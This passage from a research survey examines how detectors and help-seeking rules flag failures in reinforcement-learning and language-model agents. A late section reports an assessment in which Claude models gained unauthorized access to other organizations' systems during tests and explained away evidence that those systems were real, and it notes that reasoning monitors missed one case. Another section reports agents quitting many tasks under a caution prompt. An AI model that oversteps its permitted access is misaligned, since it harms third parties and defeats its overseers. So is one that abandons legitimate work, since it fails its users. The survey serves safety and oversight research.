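The benchmark's main results therefore compare each score after a fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free episode that began identically. This lowered the divergence detector's average from 0.901 to 0.539, barely better than guessing, and the dynamics detector's from 0.935 to 0.874. A deployed agent has no matching fault-free episode to compare with, so an alarm with a fixed threshold will go off too often at some stages of a task and too rarely at others.

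### A good ranking and a late alarm

The dynamics detector ranked faulty steps best, but it took 272 of the 334 remaining steps on average to fire. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and most faulty steps scored above their normal counterparts but below that threshold. The detector based on recent statistics took 49 steps on average. For larger movements, it took 27 steps, compared with 297 for the dynamics detector, and its AUROC was almost as good (0.899 against 0.927).

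These delays aren't a fair comparison, however, because most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores as their threshold, which permits more false alarms. If 1% of normal steps exceed a threshold, a false alarm occurs every 100 steps on average, and some will follow a fault by chance. This probably explains why the recent-statistics detector was the fastest on delayed readings, firing after 73 steps even though its AUROC was only 0.533. A fair comparison would require setting all the detectors to the same false-alarm rate.

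### Faults that build up over time

Many benchmarks simulate a fault by adding independent noise at each step. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real faults are often correlated over time. Dust on a camera lens, for example, distorts every image in much the same way. They trained agents with independent noise and then, partway through an episode, switched to correlated noise of the same size:

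$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $\phi$ is the strength of the correlation and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise.

In their simplest test, the agent observes only noise. Independent noise is unpredictable, so a dynamics model can only learn to predict its average. After the noise becomes correlated, the readings are as far from the average as before, so the prediction errors stay the same size. The dynamics detector had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50 on two kinds of correlation. The correlation made the readings easier to predict, but a model trained on independent noise could not use it.

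DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis's team proposed, uses the last ten steps instead of one. For each observed quantity, it calculates hundreds of statistics over those steps, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. An isolation forest then scores the statistics. It splits the training data at random until each point is alone, and treats a new point as unusual if only a few splits isolate it. DEXTER's AUROCs on the same two tests were 0.89 and 0.83.

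*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced these statistics with two, the average of the last ten readings and the similarity of the latest reading to the others. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the dynamics detector and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The table averages the AUROCs from the paper. Cartpole is a pole-balancing task and Reacher is a simple robot arm.

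| Test | Dynamics | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations (Cartpole and Reacher) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state itself (Cartpole and Reacher) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Minor faults (Reacher) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Severe faults (Reacher) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without measuring correlation. A likely reason is that correlated errors cancel out much less than independent ones when averaged. If readings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.32. If each reading has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, this rises to 0.92. The average thus tends to be much further from zero once the noise becomes correlated, even though individual readings are no more extreme.

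The dynamics detector remains the best of the three on severe faults, which fits its design, since a strong enough fault is obvious from a single step. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They also kept a running total of each detector's scores and set an alarm threshold on it, meant to give a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. On severe faults in Cartpole, the dynamics detector fired within three steps on average. In Reacher, as in LunarLander, good ranking didn't ensure a timely alarm. The detector's AUROC was at least 0.95 on four of the five severe faults, but on three of those four it took more than 190 of about 200 steps to fire.

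### What does a detection guarantee cover?

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector designed to catch, with a mathematical guarantee, at least a share $1-\delta$ of unfamiliar transitions. Five networks learn to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. The threshold $r_\delta$ is the value that a share $\delta$ of the networks' reconstruction errors in the training environment fall below. The detector fires if all five errors on a new transition reach the threshold.

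The calibration uses only normal data, so it can guarantee detection only with an extra assumption, that errors on unfamiliar transitions are generally at least as large as normal ones. For a single network, this gives

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{unfamiliar}) \;\ge\; P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{normal}) \;=\; 1-\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the detector catches at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions, but it also fires on 95% of normal ones. An alarm that went off at random on 95% of all steps would have the same guarantee. Requiring all five networks to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also reduce the guaranteed detection rate to as low as $1-5\delta$, or 75%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. The assumption can also fail if, for example, a frozen sensor produces readings that are easier to reconstruct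 than normal ones.

The detector performed well on AUROC, the usual measure, which does not depend on the guarantee. Its average across four simulated environments with altered physics or randomly disturbed actions was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the dynamics detector and 0.68 for DEXTER. DEXTER did better on the disturbed actions in three of the four environments.

Calibration on normal data can support a guarantee about false alarms. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) calculate how high their detector's scores rise during normal stretches of robot navigation, then set a limit that a new normal stretch should stay below with probability $1-\alpha$. The guarantee requires new normal stretches to resemble the ones used for calibration, and it doesn't cover how many failures the detector will catch. The limit varies from step to step, which helps with scores that drift over time.

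### Alarms that come in time

Detecting a change is useful only if the alarm leads to a better outcome. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. The researchers then changed the box in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

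They replayed every dangerous episode, stopping the arm earlier each time, until they found the last step at which stopping would still have prevented the fall. An alarm counted as successful only if it came before that step. The table gives the results for the dynamics detector, with the threshold set so that 1% of normal steps exceeded it. The false alarm rate is the share of episodes without a dangerous fall in which the detector fired anyway.

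| Change | AUROC for detecting the change | Dangerous falls | Preventable by stopping | Falls flagged in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

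The detector was a worse safety alarm than its average AUROC of 0.90 would lead one to expect. On average, it flagged 65% of falls in time but also fired in 81% of episodes without a fall. Two other detectors, one based on the nearest training states and one that predicted sequences of states, had about the same AUROCs but flagged fewer falls in time and fired in more of the episodes without a fall.

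When the box moved, the detector recognized the change almost perfectly, but it also fired in every harmless episode and flagged only 29% of the falls in time. That percentage is low largely because stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 falls. Over all five changes, the published rates imply that the detector flagged about 122 of the 151 preventable falls in time. Missed falls were therefore a smaller problem than the averages suggest, except with the heavy box, where the detector probably had little evidence of the change until the arm tried to lift it.

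The false alarms are harder to justify. The detector correctly detected changes to the box, but most of these changes didn't lead to a fall. Some of the alarms would still have been worth a supervisor's time, since the arm failed to deliver the large box in 86 of 100 episodes. But the arm delivered the box from the table's edge in 89 of 100 episodes, and the detector fired in about half of the harmless ones.

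### Switching to a safer controller

False alarms matter less if the response does little harm. In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025), a simulated four-rotor drone switches between a fast learned controller and a slow, cautious one. A monitor measures how likely the drone's surroundings are, not how well a model predicts the drone's movement. One network compresses a map of the nearby walls and obstacles, and a normalizing flow estimates how probable the result was in training. When that probability is too low, the cautious controller takes over.

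The researchers trained the system in one environment and tested it in another, with 100 flights in each. The table shows success rates and average flight times in the two unfamiliar environments, a room full of pillars and a large chamber reconstructed from scans of a real underground site. The sampling controller, included for comparison, simulates many random action sequences and combines the best ones.

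| Controller | Pillars | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 71%, 28 s | 76%, 38 s |
| Cautious | 94%, 60 s | 86%, 133 s |
| Switching between the two | 92%, 51 s | 84%, 51 s |
| Sampling | 93%, 37 s | 78%, 41 s |

In the chamber, switching was nearly as safe as the cautious controller and took less than half the time. This evidence is limited, because a difference of 8 successes in 100 flights could easily be due to chance. Among the pillars, switching clearly did better than the learned controller, but the sampling controller was just as reliable as switching, and faster, without any monitor. A fair test of an alarm should therefore include a comparison with the best controller that doesn't need one.

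Still, the design avoids the main problem in Haider's experiment. An unnecessary switch slows the drone a little and needs no human attention, so the monitor can be useful even if it often gives false alarms. The design works only when developers have a fallback that is reliable in the unfamiliar situation. Stopping was a poor fallback for the moving box, and many office tasks have no cautious controller to switch to.

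### Robots that back away or ask for help

InFeR adds this kind of response to a real robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot that navigates by camera. Wang, Loo and Hsu trained its controller to compress each image into a short code whose distribution stays close to a standard Gaussian. The system scores each image by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its code and that Gaussian, which has the same form as Bayesian surprise, and treats images with high scores as unfamiliar. Because the code must also predict the correct steering, the score should depend mostly on features that matter for navigation.

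The system also identifies which part of the image raised the score. If the cause is on the left or right, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise it retraces its recent movements. It stops and asks for help only after several failed attempts, for example when a camera goes black. With this system, the robot completed a 300-metre route indoors and outdoors without human intervention. One route can't establish a failure rate, but the order of responses seems sensible because it saves human attention for problems the robot can't solve by itself.

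### Watching whether the task moves forward

Instead of predicting the next state, a detector can predict how far the task should have progressed. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They found that a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activations gives a good estimate of the share of the task that remains, $\tau$. Their detector compares this estimate with the share that should remain after $t$ steps of a task that normally takes $\bar{T}$:

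$$V(t) = \tau - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\bar{T}}\Big)$$

If a task normally takes 100 steps, 40% of it should remain after 60 steps. If the estimate is that 70% remains, the score is 0.3, and the detector fires if the score is above its threshold.

This score is still a prediction error, but it is closer to what a supervisor wants to know. A change of lighting that doesn't slow the robot down has little effect on the score, but the score rises when the robot gets stuck, even if every image looks familiar.

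Bhardwaj's team tested the progress detector in simulation by adding noise, blur, colour shifts or obstructions to the camera images partway through a task. The detector, which had not trained on any corruption, had an AUROC of 0.85 over whole episodes on tasks left out of its training. A competing detector trained on labelled examples of corrupted episodes scored 0.92. On kinds of corruption missing from those examples, the progress detector scored 0.96 and the other detector 0.89.

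Elapsed time alone may explain part of this success. Once a task runs past its normal length, the expected remainder becomes negative and the score keeps rising even if the estimate of progress doesn't change. A comparison with a plain time limit would show how much the progress estimate improves detection. The method also needs a typical duration for each task, which is easier to supply for putting fruit on a plate than for open-ended work.

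A more serious limitation is that the detector measures progress without checking the goal. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction from one fruit to another, the detector's estimate of progress hardly changed. Retraining it on mismatched examples made it respond to the instruction, but reduced the share of variation in progress that it explained from 95% to 33%. The robot also reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes with a changed instruction. Because it moved competently and on schedule, the original detector would probably not have detected the error.

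## Does a surprised agent ask for help at the right moment?

The robot that kept reaching for the original fruit behaved much like an agent with goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such an agent from one that loses its skills in a new situation. An agent that keeps its skills can pursue the wrong goal effectively, which may be more dangerous than the accidents an incapable agent can cause. Such an agent also gives a surprise-based alarm very little to detect.

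### The coin that moved

Langosco's team demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level, and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the team moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

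Training could not have taught the agent which goal was correct, because getting the coin and moving right earned the same reward in every training level. In a related test, the team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, and nothing in its training makes that choice wrong. A person could settle which goal is correct by answering one question, which is the main argument for letting agents ask. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but developers can do this only for ambiguities they have thought of.

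Moving the coin doesn't change the effect of any jump, so a detector of changed dynamics wouldn't flag it. Reward predictions don't help either. The training algorithm also produces a critic, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from the game, the critic's predictions were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Running past a coin therefore causes no error in the predicted reward until the agent reaches the wall and the expected reward doesn't arrive.

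### Asking at the wall

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent could ask for help in time. They trained the agent on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins, then ran the agent on 1,000 random-coin levels. Whenever the agent asked for help, the expert chose the next action, and then the agent took over again.

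The team tried five scores, all calculated from the agent's probability distribution over its possible actions. They were the entropy of that distribution, the probabilities of the most likely action and the action the agent chose, and the logits of those two actions (the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities). All five measure how uncertain the agent is about its next action, rather than how unexpected its observations are.

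To set the thresholds, they recorded each score on ordinary levels and used its percentiles. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile of the most likely action's probability makes the agent ask for help on the 20% of ordinary steps where it is least certain. On the levels with moved coins, the agent asked on very nearly the same share of steps, whichever percentile they chose. Moving the coin therefore hardly changed how unsure the agent was overall, and these scores would detect the change with an AUROC of about 0.5.

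With each of the five scores, the agent still collected the coin more often with help than without it, even when it asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin. One likely reason is that every successful training level had ended at the wall, so the agent had little experience of being there with the game still running. Trinh's team consider this a poor time to ask, because in a real task the mistake might already have caused harm.

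They then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that scores observations instead of actions. It trains a network to map normal observations near a central point and scores each new observation by its distance from that point. It barely did better than the action scores when run on raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's own features, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. The agent now asked for help throughout the level, but the team found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

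An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than the five action scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. An agent that asks on a random 20% of steps has an 89% chance of getting at least one expert action in any ten steps, including the ten steps around the coin. An agent that makes most of its requests at the wall gets little help while it can still reach the coin easily.

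### What the agent does not represent

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh's team trained two more policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies chose whether the agent or the expert would act. Developers couldn't use this method in practice, since they rarely have access to the situations an agent will meet in deployment. Both policies did far better than all the other methods, and even better than the expert alone. The table shows how often they asked for help.

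| What the policy received | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the game | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received images asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that received the agent's features asked near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Asking there worked because many coins lay on ledges, where the expert could guide the agent to the right landing place.

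Trinh's team concludes that the agent's features don't represent the coin. The agent could earn its training reward by moving right, so it never had to learn what a coin looks like. If this is correct, no placement of the coin can surprise the agent.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The features might contain information about the coin that the policy didn't learn to use, and training a classifier to detect the coin from the features would test this more directly. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on the agent's behavior.

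Blindness to the coin also can't fully explain the poorly timed requests, because the policy that used the agent's features did far better than asking at random, even though it didn't respond to the coin. The features contained enough information to time requests well, but neither the agent's doubt nor Deep SVDD made good use of it. Li and colleagues found a similar mix of missing and poorly used information in image classifiers.

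### A wider comparison

CoinRun is only one game. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, which included grid puzzles, video games and tasks for a simulated robot arm. In total, they trained and tested more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), charges the agent for each step on which the expert acts:

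$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha\bar{R}$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the ordinary reward, $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step, and $\alpha$ sets how much each step of help lowers the score. If the expert typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, $\bar{R}$ is 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that earns 10 points with 20 steps of help scores 8. The benchmark combines results across a range of $\alpha$ values.

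Each method's threshold had to be set without access to the expert or the test environments. Danesh's team simulated the test on the training levels by letting a weaker agent, trained on fewer levels, ask the real agent for help. Methods with thresholds set this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

No single method led in more than three of the 19 environments. Leading in three is weak evidence that a method is better than the others, because the luckiest of 23 equally good methods would typically lead in about three. Asking for help at random again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

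Policies trained on the test environments did much better than the practical methods in 10 environments, so timing could still improve a lot. In 15 environments, these policies did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't learn easily usable information about when it needs help. The CoinRun result therefore looks less like a peculiarity of one game. However, all the experts were programs, and human experts may be less consistent.

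### Asking when a level takes too long

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a follow-up study of CoinRun by Czempin and colleagues. In this version, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked. The best method was a simple rule under which the agent asks with a fixed probability $q$ at every step. The probability that it has asked by step $t$ is

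$$1-(1-q)^t$$

With $q = 0.01$, this probability is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. Levels that go well end early, so the rule works like a loose time limit. Plaut compares it to a person who decides to ask for help after working on a task for a while without solving it.

The rule is the same random asking that did well in the earlier study, except that the agent now hands over control permanently. Asking when the most likely action had a low probability also worked well this time, plausibly because a request at the wall is no longer too late if the expert can take over and go back for the coin. Neither ensemble disagreement nor Deep SVDD did better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over to the expert. Plaut describes even the best methods as only moderately successful.

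The time-out rule works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. Plaut proposes a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. In that version, the rule would often trigger a request for help too late. The rule would also miss the duplicate invoice, because the agent pays it as quickly as any other. A time limit is very easy to build, though, so a surprise-based alarm should at least do better than one.

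### Learning safely with a mentor

Under strong assumptions, asking for help can keep an agent almost as safe as the mentor it asks. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that has to learn where some mistakes are irreparable. Trial and error doesn't work there, because the agent would discover that an action is fatal only after taking it. But it can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

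Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, when the agent's input is $x_t$. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is the product of these values. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the action the mentor would choose. The agent should bring its regret close to zero while asking on a smaller and smaller share of steps.

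To decide when to ask, the agent needs some way to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If $L$ is 0.1 and two inputs are 0.2 apart, applying the mentor's answer for one input to the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

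This assumption isn't enough, because if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough that an agent could learn it in a setting where mistakes are harmless.

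Given both assumptions, the agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. At each step it usually follows one of them, but it asks the mentor in two cases. It asks at random with a small probability, and the answers show which candidates are right, so mistakes stay rare. It also asks when the mentor has never recommended the proposed action for a similar input, which limits the harm of any single mistake. As the number of steps grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

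The regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent requests help may approach zero very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. Over a million steps, this formula gives requests on up to 10% of steps with one dimension and 72% with ten. These are upper limits, so an agent might do better, but they guarantee little for an agent that observes images, which have many dimensions.

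*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even though the agent can never start over after a mistake.

CoinRun illustrates how the similarity assumption can fail. If an agent's features leave out the coin, two situations that differ only in the coin's position are at distance zero. The assumption requires the mentor's action in one to work equally well in the other, but it won't if the coin is behind the agent in one and ahead of it in the other. The guarantee doesn't apply to such features, and the agent would have no reason to ask for help. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs perfectly accurate distances between situations and calls this unrealistic.

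### Letting language-model agents quit

Developers can give a language-model agent written instructions about when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users' requests are harmless but leave out something important. For example, a request might not specify which Alice Smith should get delivery access. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

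Telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average and barely affected helpfulness. A more specific prompt required agents to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety without and with the prompt | Helpfulness without and with the prompt |
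|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks yet remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues think this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed or handled badly anyway. Helpfulness was also only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so it could not drop far.

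A bigger limitation is that the benchmark's designers built a potential risk into every task, so the results don't show how often the prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work, which is the false-alarm rate that matters in deployment. Plaut, who worked on the study, adds that a general instruction to be careful, which the experiment didn't test, might have improved safety just as much.

The prompt may have an advantage over surprise-based signals because it instructs the model to consider the consequences of its actions. An agent can therefore stop before a dangerous action even when the situation is ordinary.

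### Recognizing the evidence and carrying on

Even good evidence that something is wrong doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The assessment identifies two recurring problems: the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete their tasks.

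The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only about 1% as signs of a real system, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address the question for the rest. The model could evidently recognize the evidence, but the context changed how it interpreted it. A surprise score calculated in that context might well have stayed low, because a realistic website is to be expected in an elaborate imitation of the internet.

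The model didn't necessarily act differently when it acknowledged evidence that its target was real. Anthropic reran it from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan and gave it stronger evidence. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Telling the model unambiguously that the system was real stopped the original plan in every run, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

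The timing of a reminder also mattered. The model stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder of which systems the task covered was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. These percentages are approximate, because the reruns used edited transcripts and language models graded the results. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

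An agent can therefore explain away an alarm that only adds a warning to its context. Having separate software pause the agent until a person responds is safer. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents. Its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

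## Do perplexity and token probabilities predict the failures of language-model agents?

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on what the agent writes about its situation. Token probabilities exist for everything the agent reads and writes, even if it never expresses doubt. If they differ between successful and failed runs, they could provide an alarm that needs little extra compute.

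Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, divide the surprisal of a whole run into parts. The agent receives a request $o_0$, then alternates between actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$. If $h_{t-1}$ is everything that came before step $t$, the total is

$$S = -\log_2 p(o_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[-\log_2 p(a_t \mid h_{t-1}) - \log_2 p(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)\big]$$

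The action terms cover the agent's words and commands, and the observation terms cover what it then reads, such as a customer's reply or a tool's output. A third quantity, how much the meaning varies across repeated samples of the same step, requires more computation.

Each of these has a drawback. If an agent asks a customer for a booking reference of six letters or digits, there are about 2.2 billion possible references, so a valid reply has a surprisal of about 31 bits even though it is exactly what the agent asked for. The action terms avoid this problem, but many leading commercial models don't reliably provide token probabilities. Sampling works with any model, but taking ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500 generations. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that developers often can't repeat a whole run, because a second run might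 send a second email.

### Different words for the same answer

Token probabilities also measure uncertainty about wording, which rarely matters. Lin and colleagues give "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as answers with the same meaning. If a model uses them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, their entropy is 1.57 bits, compared with 1 bit for an agent that is equally likely to grant or refuse a refund.

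Semantic entropy removes this effect by grouping the sampled answers by meaning, adding up the probabilities within each group and calculating the entropy over the groups. It is zero for the answers about Paris and still 1 bit for the answers about the refund.

Actions are harder to group than answers. Two commands that differ only in a file name look almost identical, but one may delete a temporary file and the other a customer database. An agent may also have several good ways to continue. If it is equally likely to look up an order first or ask for the customer's name first, its entropy is 1 bit even though either choice is fine. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a high uncertainty score at one step can mean either that the agent has several good actions to choose from or that it doesn't know the right one.

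### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet?

A developer who trains an image classifier can usually look through the training data, but a company that builds an agent on a large language model may not be able to. The model has trained on much of the internet and then on conversations and examples of tool use, and its developer may not publish any of this data. An invoice in Portuguese could be new to the company's agent but ordinary to the underlying model. Surprisal also depends on context. After twenty lines of a log in a strange format, the next line may have low surprisal even if the format did not appear in the model's training data.

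Earlier research used smaller models with a known training set. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared density scores, such as perplexity, with a classifier's confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. Density scores were better at detecting changes in topic or style, while the classifier's confidence was better at detecting new categories. Both generally failed on test sets that other researchers had designed to be difficult. So perplexity, much like likelihood in image models, depended more on the general character of the input than on whether the model answered correctly.

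In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2023), Jie Ren and colleagues found that perplexity was unreliable for detecting unfamiliar documents in summarization and translation. A score based on the model's embeddings (its internal features for a text) worked much better.

*GEM* (Wu, Cheng et al., 2026) applies embeddings to agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. Such an agent may receive an instruction it can't carry out, for example because the device lacks the function or the app is newer than the agent's training data. If it tries anyway, it might press the wrong buttons and reset the phone.

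GEM converts each training screenshot and its instruction into an embedding $e_i$, finds the average embedding $\mu$, and calculates the distance $d_i = \lVert e_i - \mu \rVert$. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to these distances and accepts a new input if its distance lies within a chosen number of standard deviations of any Gaussian's centre. For example, if the centres are at 10 and 14, each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit is three standard deviations, GEM accepts distances from 8.5 to 11.5 and from 12.5 to 15.5. It flags inputs at distances of 5 and 12 as well as 20.

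Wu's team trained an agent on AITZ, a dataset covering more than 70 Android apps, and tested whether GEM could distinguish new AITZ examples from those in eight other datasets. GEM's accuracy was 100% on five of the eight and at least 89.5% on the other three. Using the entropy of the agent's output to make the distinction gave an AUROC of only 0.67 for phones and about 0.57 for computers and web browsers.

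These results are less useful for oversight than they look. The test counted an input as unfamiliar if it came from another dataset, whether or not the agent could handle it. The perfect accuracy may partly reflect differences in how the datasets' creators took and formatted their screenshots. Wu and colleagues also noticed that the agent tended to succeed more often on examples farther from the average embedding, the opposite of what we would expect if distance measured difficulty. Because GEM keeps only the distance, it has the same limitation as the typicality test.

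When Wu's team used embeddings from OS-Atlas, a model built for operating screens, GEM's accuracy on phones fell to 33%. They think this happened because OS-Atlas had already trained on most of the phone datasets in the test. If so, the low accuracy isn't really a flaw in the detector, because those datasets were already familiar to the model. But accuracy was also about 30% with two older models that have coarser vision, so prior exposure isn't the only possible cause.

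GEM helped in one practical test. On a mixture of AITZ and one other dataset, the share of steps with the correct action rose from 49.4% to 58.8% when the agent passed the steps GEM flagged to GPT-4o, a larger model. Wu and colleagues did not compare this with passing on the same number of steps at random, which has been a surprisingly strong baseline in games.

### Probabilities that are too high but still informative

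A model's probabilities are calibrated if about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.80 are correct, and likewise for every other value. A model can rank correct answers above wrong ones without being well calibrated, and vice versa. A model that assigns 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.95 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its probabilities detect errors with an AUROC of 1.0. A model that is right 70% of the time and always assigns 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

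Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each token follows a given text, and large pretrained models can be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, instead rewards it for giving preferred answers, so its probabilities no longer have to match any frequency.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) tested 15 models fine-tuned for chat. All were miscalibrated, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the others. However, models that did well on the questions tended to give lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones, and this difference was clearer in more accurate models. The models could improve their scores by declining to answer when the probability fell below a threshold set using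 a few labelled examples.

This is good evidence that token probabilities contain information about errors. But multiple-choice questions are nearly ideal for detecting errors this way. Each answer is a single letter, so wording doesn't matter, and only one answer is correct. An agent, by contrast, may write thousands of tokens before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

### The same score on different agents

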